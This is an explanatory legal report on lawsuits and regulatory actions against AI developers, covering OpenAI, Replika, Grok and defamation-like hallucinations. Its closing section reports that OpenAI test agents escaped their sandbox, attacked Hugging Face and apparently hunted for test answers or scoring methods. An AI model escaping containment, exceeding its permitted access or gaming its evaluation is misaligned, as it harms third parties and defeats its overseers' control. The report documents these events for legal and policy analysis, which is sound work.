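States have followed a similar plan before. In October 2023, 33 states filed a joint federal complaint against Meta, and others sued separately. They alleged that Meta had assured the public that Instagram and Facebook were safe for young people, despite internal research showing harm, and had designed the platforms to keep young users hooked. They also accused it of collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the OpenAI suits repeat the main allegations about false assurances, features that build dependence, and children's data.

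In 2024 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the Meta cases, let most of the states' claims proceed. In August 2026 Meta settled for $18 billion, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report. The agreement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. It required Meta to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The measures applied only to Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt them.

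The settlement shows that these suits can change a product as well as its advertising, but not that a court would accept the same theory against OpenAI. It also came nearly three years after the first complaints. The states began with better evidence against Meta because Frances Haugen, a former employee, had made public thousands of internal documents in 2021, including research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. Florida's complaint against OpenAI draws mostly on published studies, news reports, other people's lawsuits and statements by former employees, so the states need OpenAI's records to match the evidence in the Meta cases.

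Florida expressly disclaimed any federal claim in its suit against OpenAI, apparently because of its experience suing Meta. It had sued Meta in federal court under COPPA, and that case became part of the proceeding in California. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reports that Rogers later refused to return the case to Florida for trial because COPPA generally required the state to sue where Meta was located.

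### OpenAI's response and the first rulings

OpenAI nevertheless moved the Florida case to federal court, arguing that the references to COPPA raised a question of federal law. On 10 July, Florida asked Judge Aileen Cannon to return it to state court and make OpenAI pay the resulting costs, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). By 10 September the federal court had returned the case. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported the court's ruling that state consumer protection claims do not fall under its jurisdiction merely because they rest on a violation of federal law. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case and does not bind courts elsewhere, but the October states can cite it if OpenAI tries to move their children's data claims to federal court on the same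 grounds.

After the October suits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing its "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face. In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations.

The Associated Press noted that all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate the chatbot's new version. If so, OpenAI can argue that an order about the old product is unnecessary, though it could still face penalties for earlier statements. The states reply that the new version may be no safer. Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, said in October that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults for now.

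On 28 September, before any trial, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion also targets Altman. Florida cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked into outside servers and entered government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The motion was still undecided in mid-November (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*).

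The request to keep minors off ChatGPT follows from the complaint, but the limit on new models is much harder to justify. In June Florida asked the court to end misleading statements, unfair practices and the unlawful collection of children's data. It did not ask for control over how OpenAI develops models, which the company does mostly in California. A Florida court will generally look for a substantial likelihood that the state will win before granting a temporary injunction, and it should fit the order to the violations alleged. Proof that an advertisement misled parents would not justify halting research on a model not yet offered to the public. The state would have a better argument if it could show that the development work itself endangers Floridians, but that would be closer to a nuisance claim than a deception claim.

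British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September 2026. A Canadian court would not apply Section 230 or the First Amendment, which are likely to be central to OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT's replies in the American cases. Canada's constitution protects expression too, but it expressly allows reasonable limits that the government can justify.

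## Italy's data protection authority against ChatGPT and Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), could act against OpenAI without going to court, unlike Florida's attorney general. The Garante is separate from the competition authority that dealt with DeepSeek's warnings. In 2023 it stopped ChatGPT ten days after the software fault that drew its attention. It later fined OpenAI 15 million euros, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

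### The block of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 an error let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. The Garante read about this in the press and opened a broader investigation. It suspected that OpenAI had no lawful basis for training on personal data, had not told people about the training, and did not check whether users were children. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people.

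On 30 March the authority's president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The order did not explicitly require this, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type.

OpenAI's leaders met the authority on 5 April and offered changes in letters over the next two days, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the block on nine conditions. They required OpenAI to:

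- publish a notice explaining the training, both to users and to people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data it had collected;
- give both groups online tools to object to the use of their data, and let people have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased;
- stop citing its contract with users as the basis for training on their conversations, and rely on consent or legitimate interests instead;
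- ask users their age on entry, and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May;
- run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, with content agreed in advance.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the conditions due by then, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, 29 days after the order. Among the changes, new users had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. A child could easily fake these checks. In September OpenAI chose a stronger check for Italy, hiring a company called Yoti to estimate users' ages from a selfie or verify them from an identity document.

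### What the Garante found

The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December (Garante Privacy, 2024). It found violations on four main points (full text in Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024).

Under the GDPR, a company must choose its lawful basis for using personal data, including to train a model, before it starts, and must be able to prove that it did. ChatGPT went public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI and its lawyers began documenting their reasoning about the lawful basis in January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. OpenAI argued that it had launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered it and begun using it as a service. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, replied that the law applied from the day OpenAI offered the service, however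 unexpected its success.

The Garante found only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis in time. It did not decide whether legitimate interests, the basis OpenAI chose, could justify training on text from the open web. OpenAI had told the authority that more than 99 percent of its initial training data came from public sources, and that it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needed that information to learn how language works.

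Transparency requires that information about how a company uses people's data be clear and easy to find. In March 2023 OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English, and the sign-up page placed the link to it where new users would not see it before entering their details. The policy referred to improving services and conducting research, but did not explain that this included training language models, and it contained no information for non-users. OpenAI pointed to a pop-up warning that staff might review conversations, and to some 170 research papers, posts and other documents it had published since 2016. The Garante saw no reason why an ordinary person would have looked for these documents. It also found OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's popularity was a surprise hard to reconcile with its claim that the public had been following its research.

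A company must report a data breach to the competent authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI reported its breach on time, but to the authority in Ireland, where it was about to set up a subsidiary. It said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would tell the others. Because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, the Garante held that it should have reported the breach to the authority of every country with affected users.

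*Age checks.* The GDPR requires companies to take measures suited to the risks, with particular care for children. OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13 and required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, but OpenAI did not check users' ages. It answered that no law required age verification, that it did not aim ChatGPT at children, and that its filters protected users of all ages. The Garante focused on OpenAI's contract with users, which was its lawful basis for processing their data to provide the service. Without age checks, OpenAI could not show that its contracts with teenagers were valid. The Garante dropped a separate charge under the GDPR's rule on children's consent because OpenAI had not relied on consent.

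The Garante fined OpenAI 9 million euros for the lawful basis, transparency and age violations together, and 320,000 euros for the missing notice. The remaining 5.68 million euros, more than a third of the total, was for disobeying the order to run an information campaign. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers without agreeing the content with the authority. OpenAI later called this a misunderstanding. The authority also ordered a new six-month campaign.

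### How the case moved to Ireland

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it on the first ground, that Italy was no longer the country entitled to decide, and did not examine the other nine. The annulment cancelled the fine and the campaign order, but no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the GDPR.

The ground was the *lead-authority rule*, also called the one-stop shop. Normally each data protection authority enforces the GDPR in its own country. If a company has an establishment in the EU and its processing affects people in several member states, the authority where it has its main or only establishment takes the lead. The others can comment and object, but the company deals with one regulator and receives one decision. A company with no EU establishment may face every national authority at once. OpenAI was in that position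 until 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority recognised its Dublin subsidiary. The Garante had sent OpenAI its formal charges three weeks earlier.

The Garante knew about the rule and had tried to work around it. It sent Ireland the issues it considered ongoing, including false statements about people and whether legitimate interests could justify the training. It kept the violations it considered complete before February 2024. Judge Damiana Colla found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made a final decision. The Garante stressed that the opinion dealt with continuing violations, but the judge noted that the EDPB had qualified this with the word "mainly". She added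 that a court should not have to work out what kind of violation occurred before it can tell which authority was allowed to investigate.

That last point is sensible, but it creates a problem for the breach notice, because OpenAI's 72-hour deadline passed on 23 March 2023, the day before it incorporated its Irish company. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find the court's reasoning on competence unpersuasive. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), they doubt that the Irish authority has power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If it does not, no authority can punish that conduct. They also warn that other foreign developers could launch without an EU base and later set one up in the country they prefer, which would move every unfinished case there.

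A single judge issued this first-instance ruling and ordered each side to pay its own legal costs because the questions were new. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, and no appeal appears to have been made public since. The Garante Privacy website carries a notice that the authority has "temporarily" removed the decision.

The ruling largely preserves the power to impose emergency blocks. The judge noted that any national authority can still take provisional measures when it urgently needs to protect people's rights. The GDPR allows such measures only in exceptional circumstances and for at most three months. A company with a Dublin office could still face a block like the one in 2023, but the Garante would need the Irish authority or the EDPB to keep the block in place longer.

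### Replika

The Garante had used the same emergency power two months before it blocked ChatGPT. Replika, made by the American company Luka, is a companion chatbot that users can treat as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. On 2 February 2023 the authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Opening an account required only a name, an email address and a gender. Replika did not block users even when they told it they were minors, and reviewers in the app stores had complained of sexual content. The Garante added that Luka could not rely on a contract to process children's data, because children cannot make one.

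In June 2023 the authority suspended the block, subject to conditions that included a better privacy notice and an age gate. Anyone who entered an age under 18 would have to wait 24 hours before trying again, to stop children from just typing an earlier birth year.

The Garante fined Luka 5 million euros in its final decision of April 2025. It found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a lawful basis for each of its uses of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no age checks although it said it excluded minors. The authority also tested the new age gate and found it still deficient. After signing up, users could change the birth date in their profile without any check, and they could avoid the 24-hour wait by opening a private browser window. The Garante ordered Luka to fix these problems and opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

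The best-known change to Replika, the removal of erotic role-play, is harder to attribute to the Garante. Luka removed the feature for users everywhere within days of the block, and many users said their companion had become cold or lost its personality. In March, Luka restored it for people who had joined before February. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, said the removal had nothing to do with Italy. The timing makes it plausible that the order influenced Luka, but the order did not require it to remove the feature for adults in other countries. The episode shows that a sudden change to a companion chatbot can distress the fragile users a regulator wants to protect.

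The reasoning in the OpenAI ruling would not help a company without an EU establishment, such as Luka when the Garante acted. The Garante has continued to bring such cases. Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale e tutela dei minori* (2026) reports that it fined Character Technologies 158,000 euros in July 2026 over its handling of minors' data. The fine is small compared with the company's computing costs.

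### Why an order to stop is faster than a lawsuit

Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies took 15 months to settle. The Garante obtained changes to ChatGPT in less than a month, mainly because it had less to prove and did not need a judge. It did not have to show that ChatGPT had injured anyone. Because the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company, a missing document or age check was enough for the regulator to act. The order took effect at once, and OpenAI could argue its case afterwards.

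A blocked company loses users every day until it satisfies the regulator, whereas a defendant in a damages suit keeps selling its product during the case. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) attributes the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age checks to the block, and all three remained in place after the fine was annulled. It reports no other final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had opened investigations.

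The Irish authority has also obtained quick results, so a company that moves to Dublin can still face urgent action. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. That August it went to Ireland's High Court to stop X from training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' public X posts, and within weeks X agreed to stop permanently.

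The authority's quick decisions can be wrong, and users lose the service in the meantime. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT block. Output then recovered as more people used tools that disguise their location. A block also compensates nobody, and it works best on features a company can change in a few weeks. OpenAI added notices and forms to ChatGPT but did not have to retrain the model.

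### Whether unlawful training taints the model

If a company used personal data unlawfully to train a model, a regulator might try to stop the company from using the model at all. The main guidance on this is the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024. The Irish authority requested it after its dealings with Meta, and the Board adopted it in December 2024. The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind courts.

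Much depends on whether the finished model still contains personal data. OpenAI told the Garante that its model consists of strings of numbers, not a database, and that personal data "dematerialises" when the company breaks text into fragments for training. The EDPB did not accept that models are always free of personal data. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in the training text, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Researchers led by Milad Nasr found evidence against OpenAI's argument in 2023, when they made ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training text, including people's contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. According to DLA Piper (2026), France's authority requires developers to analyse this risk whenever they train on personal data, whatever the result.

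The EDPB then distinguished three situations:

- If the model still contains personal data and the developer itself uses it, the authority decides case by case how far the unlawful training affects that use.
- If another company deploys such a model, that company should have made a reasonable check of how the developer trained it, for instance whether a regulator or court had already found a violation.
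- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not taint its later use.

Unlawful training therefore does not automatically make a model illegal. An authority can still fine the developer for the training, and in serious cases the EDPB would let the authority order the developer to delete the model. The third situation could tempt developers to train first and remove the personal data later, but few are likely to benefit because it is difficult to prove that a large language model is anonymous.

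Even if the Garante's findings against OpenAI had survived, they would have been a weak reason to delete a model. OpenAI documented its lawful basis too late, and deletion would be out of proportion to that fault if legitimate interests could have justified the training all along. The Garante left that question to Ireland. If legitimate interests could not have justified the training, the problem would be much more serious.

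The EDPB also explained how authorities should apply the legitimate interests test to AI. It accepted that building a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. To assess necessity, regulators should ask whether the developer could have managed with less personal data. In the balancing step, they should consider whether people could reasonably expect this use of what they had posted, and whether filters or a right to object reduced the harm. The tools that the Garante made OpenAI introduce would count in the company's favour on this last point, although OpenAI added them after the training.

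The rulings since then have mostly helped developers. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training on public posts, provisionally accepting legitimate interests as the legal basis. Meta resumed the training that month, with clearer notices and an easier way to object than it had first planned. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people in it. A business that deploys someone else's model could use this ruling to argue that the model contains no personal data for that business, even if the developer could extract some.

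The European Commission wants to write part of this into law. Its Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would state in the GDPR that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. It would also narrow the definition of personal data. The proposal would keep the balancing test, so a developer that ignored people's rights could still fail it. But it would make it harder to argue that training on public text needs everyone's consent. Negotiations were continuing in June 2026.

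## Complaints over false statements and fake images of real people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in December 2020, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. But Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where ChatGPT placed the crime. He said the chatbot also got his sons' age gap roughly right, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

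Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. On 20 March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb took his case to Norway's data protection authority, which applies the GDPR even though Norway is outside the EU. In its complaint, noyb (2025) asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and "fine-tune" its model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models.

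### The duty to be accurate

Holmen's complaint is based on the GDPR's accuracy duty in Article 5(1)(d), which requires companies to take "every reasonable step" against errors. Article 16 gives people the right to have false data about them corrected. Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased on certain grounds, for instance if the company processed it unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond to these requests.

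These rules suit a bank that has wrongly recorded an unpaid debt, because the bank can find the entry, change it and tell whoever received it. In Holmen's case, OpenAI has one comparable record, the saved conversation, which noyb said still existed when noyb filed its complaint. OpenAI can delete that conversation, but this would not stop ChatGPT from giving someone else a similar answer.

Many texts that introduce a named private individual from a named town are news reports about crimes, and the model may have followed that pattern when it falsely wrote that Holmen had killed his children. A few true details may have come from the training data or from chance. The model probably contains no sentence making the false claim, so OpenAI has to change what the model is likely to write or intercept the output afterwards.

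A filter is the quickest way to do this. OpenAI can check questions and answers for Holmen's name and block the reply without changing the model. But a simple filter also blocks true statements, and it affects everyone with the same name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier falsely described as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. A name filter can also miss a misspelling or a description such as "the father of three from Trondheim". A complete block would keep little from other people in Holmen's case, because he has no public life, but for a politician it would hide a great deal that voters are entitled to know.

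Web search lets the model read current pages before it answers. noyb accepted that this might make the false story about Holmen less likely to recur. Search helps less when there are few reliable pages about a person, and the model can still confuse two people with the same name or repeat an error from a page it finds. Search also doesn't change the model's underlying tendency to produce the false story, so the story could return in a product that uses the same model without search.

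Retraining is the only one of these measures that changes the model. OpenAI could tune it on correct answers about Holmen, but the correction might not carry over to a differently worded question or another language. OpenAI might also have to repeat the tuning for each new model, and it would mean training on more facts about a man who never wanted to be in the system. Training a new model from scratch without his data would be extremely expensive and might not help, because a model can invent a story about a name it has never seen. Researchers can sometimes edit a single fact a model has learned, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the model invented the murder rather than learning it as a fact.

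A more useful order might require OpenAI to tune the model to respond "I don't know who that is" when it lacks reliable information about a person. This would also protect people who never complain, though the model would sometimes refuse when it could have answered correctly. To check the result, a regulator would have to ask about many private individuals, several times each and in different words, because the answers vary. The GDPR requires reasonable steps, so OpenAI could comply even if the model still made some errors.

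noyb goes too far when it treats OpenAI's warning that output "may not always be accurate" as an admission that the model cannot comply. OpenAI has admitted that errors happen. The authority still has to decide whether the company could reasonably have prevented more of them.

### Two complaints without a decision

noyb had brought a similar complaint in Austria on 29 April 2024, over a public figure's date of birth. He was Max Schrems, noyb's founder, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date instead of admitting that it did not have the information. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and the company refused, arguing that correction was not possible. It could block the date only by blocking all information about him, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people,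 and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). OpenAI also did not disclose what data it held on him or where that data came from, although the GDPR gives people a right to know both.

Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a company may not use a system to generate data about people if the system cannot produce accurate results. Strictly applied, this would rule out asking any current language model about a living person. An authority could more easily defend an order to stop the chatbot from guessing birth dates, which are easy to check and which it can leave out.

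Both complaints went to the Irish authority under the lead-authority rule. Austria's authority first tried to settle the Schrems case, and in June 2024 OpenAI sent him a reply that noyb considered incomplete. The Irish authority passed the case to its complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The group's page *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending in October 2026, nearly two and a half years after noyb filed it.

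In Holmen's case, noyb tried to avoid the Irish authority by complaining only about OpenAI's American company. It argued that the Dublin office mostly employed sales staff and had no real power over the model. But the Irish authority had taken the lead by 30 June 2025, and the case was still pending in November 2026, according to noyb's case log.

### Whether an invented statement is personal data

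OpenAI's best legal argument may be that the accuracy principle does not apply. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and the lawyer Per Meyerdierks point out that a hallucination is new text, not a faulty copy of something in the training data. They regard the ability to produce such text as inherent in the technology and part of its value. In their view, whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual.

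Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so people can demand correction of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not of the model. On that view, Holmen might be able to get only a filter. The European Data Protection Board later declined to assume that models are always free of personal data, which leaves more room for an order to retrain.

The argument that a text generator makes no factual record is much weaker when applied to the answer itself. A rule about inaccurate personal data would be pointless if false information did not count as personal data. The information also does not have to come from a file of facts. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. ChatGPT used Holmen's full name and described his supposed crimes as real events, so its answer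 would count even on Jansen's test. The test is more useful for a story that a user openly requests as fiction, where demanding accuracy makes little sense.

A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that users are likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as accurate, and that telling them about its limits is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. In remarks quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, noyb similarly objected that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may be untrue.

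### Walters v. OpenAI

In the United States, such warnings helped OpenAI win a defamation suit brought in Georgia by Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. The chatbot replied that the complaint accused him of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025).

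Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be wrong. He admitted that he had not believed the answer, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

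Walters would have lost even without the warnings. As a public figure, he had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and he could not, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025). Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, adds that he failed to prove even negligence and could not recover any damages.

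The case was unusually weak because the only known reader did not believe the false statement. An employer who rejected a job applicant after reading a similar answer would be a much better witness. The applicant would probably be a private individual and so would not have to prove actual malice. Cason's ruling does not bind other courts or settle how they should treat a reader who ignored the warnings.

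Holmen would have had a different problem in an American court, because defamation requires that the statement reach someone other than its subject, and as far as anyone knows, ChatGPT gave the answer only to him. Under the GDPR he can complain before anyone else sees the statement, and he does not have to prove fault or damage. The authority can order a correction and perhaps fine OpenAI, but it cannot award him compensation.

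### Grok's images of real people

Grok, xAI's chatbot, raised a different problem because its users asked for the false images. xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images in December 2025. People on the social network X soon used them to undress or sexualise real people in photographs, mostly women but also children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that number from a sample.

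A developer can prevent fake images that undress real people much more easily than it can correct false biographies. OpenAI has to distinguish true statements from false ones to keep ChatGPT from making false statements about Holmen, while xAI can have Grok refuse a whole category of image requests without knowing anything about the person pictured. Some requests, such as those for swimwear advertisements, will be hard to classify, and users will look for ways around the filter, but the company does not have to handle each person's case separately.

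Regulators reacted within days, under quite different laws.

| Authority | Law | First formal step in 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Investigation opened 12 January | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair competition | Investigation opened 14 January; demand to stop sent 16 January | $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law |
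| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation opened 26 January | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Ireland's data protection authority | GDPR | Inquiry opened 17 February | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January and given it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. In January X limited image generation to paying users and then, on the day California opened its investigation, announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Ofcom called the change a "welcome development" but kept its case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

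The main changes to Grok therefore came within about two weeks, before any of the four authorities had found a violation. Public outrage and pressure from several governments hit X at the same time, so nobody can say which of them led to the changes. The restriction to paying users was a poor safeguard because subscribers could still make the images. X's later limits also left gaps. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform.

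The formal cases have been much slower. Nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom did discover that some account holders could see age-restricted pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this at once. But the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case. On 14 October Ofcom set aside its questions about children's access to pornography to focus on illegal content.

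Ofcom's case concerns X as a social network. The Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated image shared there like any other post. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites and it cannot generate pornography. Grok is unlikely to be exempt, but a companion chatbot that harmed its user in private might be.

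The European Commission's case is about whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network. In December, Vergnolle still described it as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. A separate EU ban on AI tools for making fake nude images took effect that week. That ban covers the product directly, so a regulator should not have to show that a platform's whole risk management system was inadequate.

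Ireland's inquiry into the images could help people who have never used X, because the GDPR protects anyone whose photograph a company processes. In a separate matter in November, the authority quickly got X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered (EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*).

### The American suits and a British MP's claim

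On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon used their UDAP laws to sue several of Elon Musk's companies, including xAI under its new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that the companies left out safeguards that most major developers use and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users. In its published system instructions, Grok was told to "assume good intent" and advised that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was underage.

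The company answered that "bad actors" had misused Grok, that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections, and that it reports offenders to the police. This defense resembles the argument that eventually prevailed in the Rytr case. But the FTC never alleged that Rytr knew about particular misuse, whereas Virginia can point to the system instructions and to the months after January, when the companies certainly knew what users were doing.

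The deception claim has a weakness, because a company that advertises a chatbot as willing to answer "spicy questions" has hardly led customers to expect strict limits on sexual content. The state's best evidence is probably X's January announcement about images of real people. Virginia says the announcement was misleading because users could still make such images in Grok's separate app and on its website, which is a specific claim that the state can test. Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) likewise accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe.

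Virginia's complaint, as Rankin quotes it, emphasises consumers' exposure to harmful images. The women in the pictures may not be consumers of Grok, and the penalties of $2,500 per wilful violation would not compensate them. Their own claims are more likely to rest on privacy law. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, sued xAI in the High Court in London in June 2026 for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Users had made Grok produce sexualised images of her after she criticised Musk and the chatbot.

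*UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Asato wants damages and an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images of her. If xAI blocked only her name, a user could still upload her photograph without naming her. If it blocked her face, it would have to scan other people's pictures for her face, which raises other privacy problems. A general ban on sexualised edits of real people would avoid both difficulties, but a court hearing one person's claim may hesitate to order a safeguard for everyone.

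## California against OpenAI over escaped test agents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack that the company's test agents made on Hugging Face in July. Unlike the images in the Grok suits, which users requested, nobody asked for the attack. Iowa's suit, filed a month earlier, included one count on agent testing, but California's whole case is about it. That makes the case the first large test of consumer protection law on a *frontier risk*, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as a major cyberattack or a developer's loss of control over its agents.

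The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. The state brings two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. It makes its allegations "based on information and belief". *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) explains that this is the usual wording for facts a plaintiff does not know first-hand.

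### The attack and what OpenAI knew

To measure accurately how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. Agents running on these models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with almost no connection to the outside, but they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that developers share.

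Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the complaint's figures. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

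OpenAI let two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. OpenAI said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. On either account, nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

What OpenAI's staff knew matters more to the case. The complaint alleges that for weeks they ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence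 of whether OpenAI could have stopped them.

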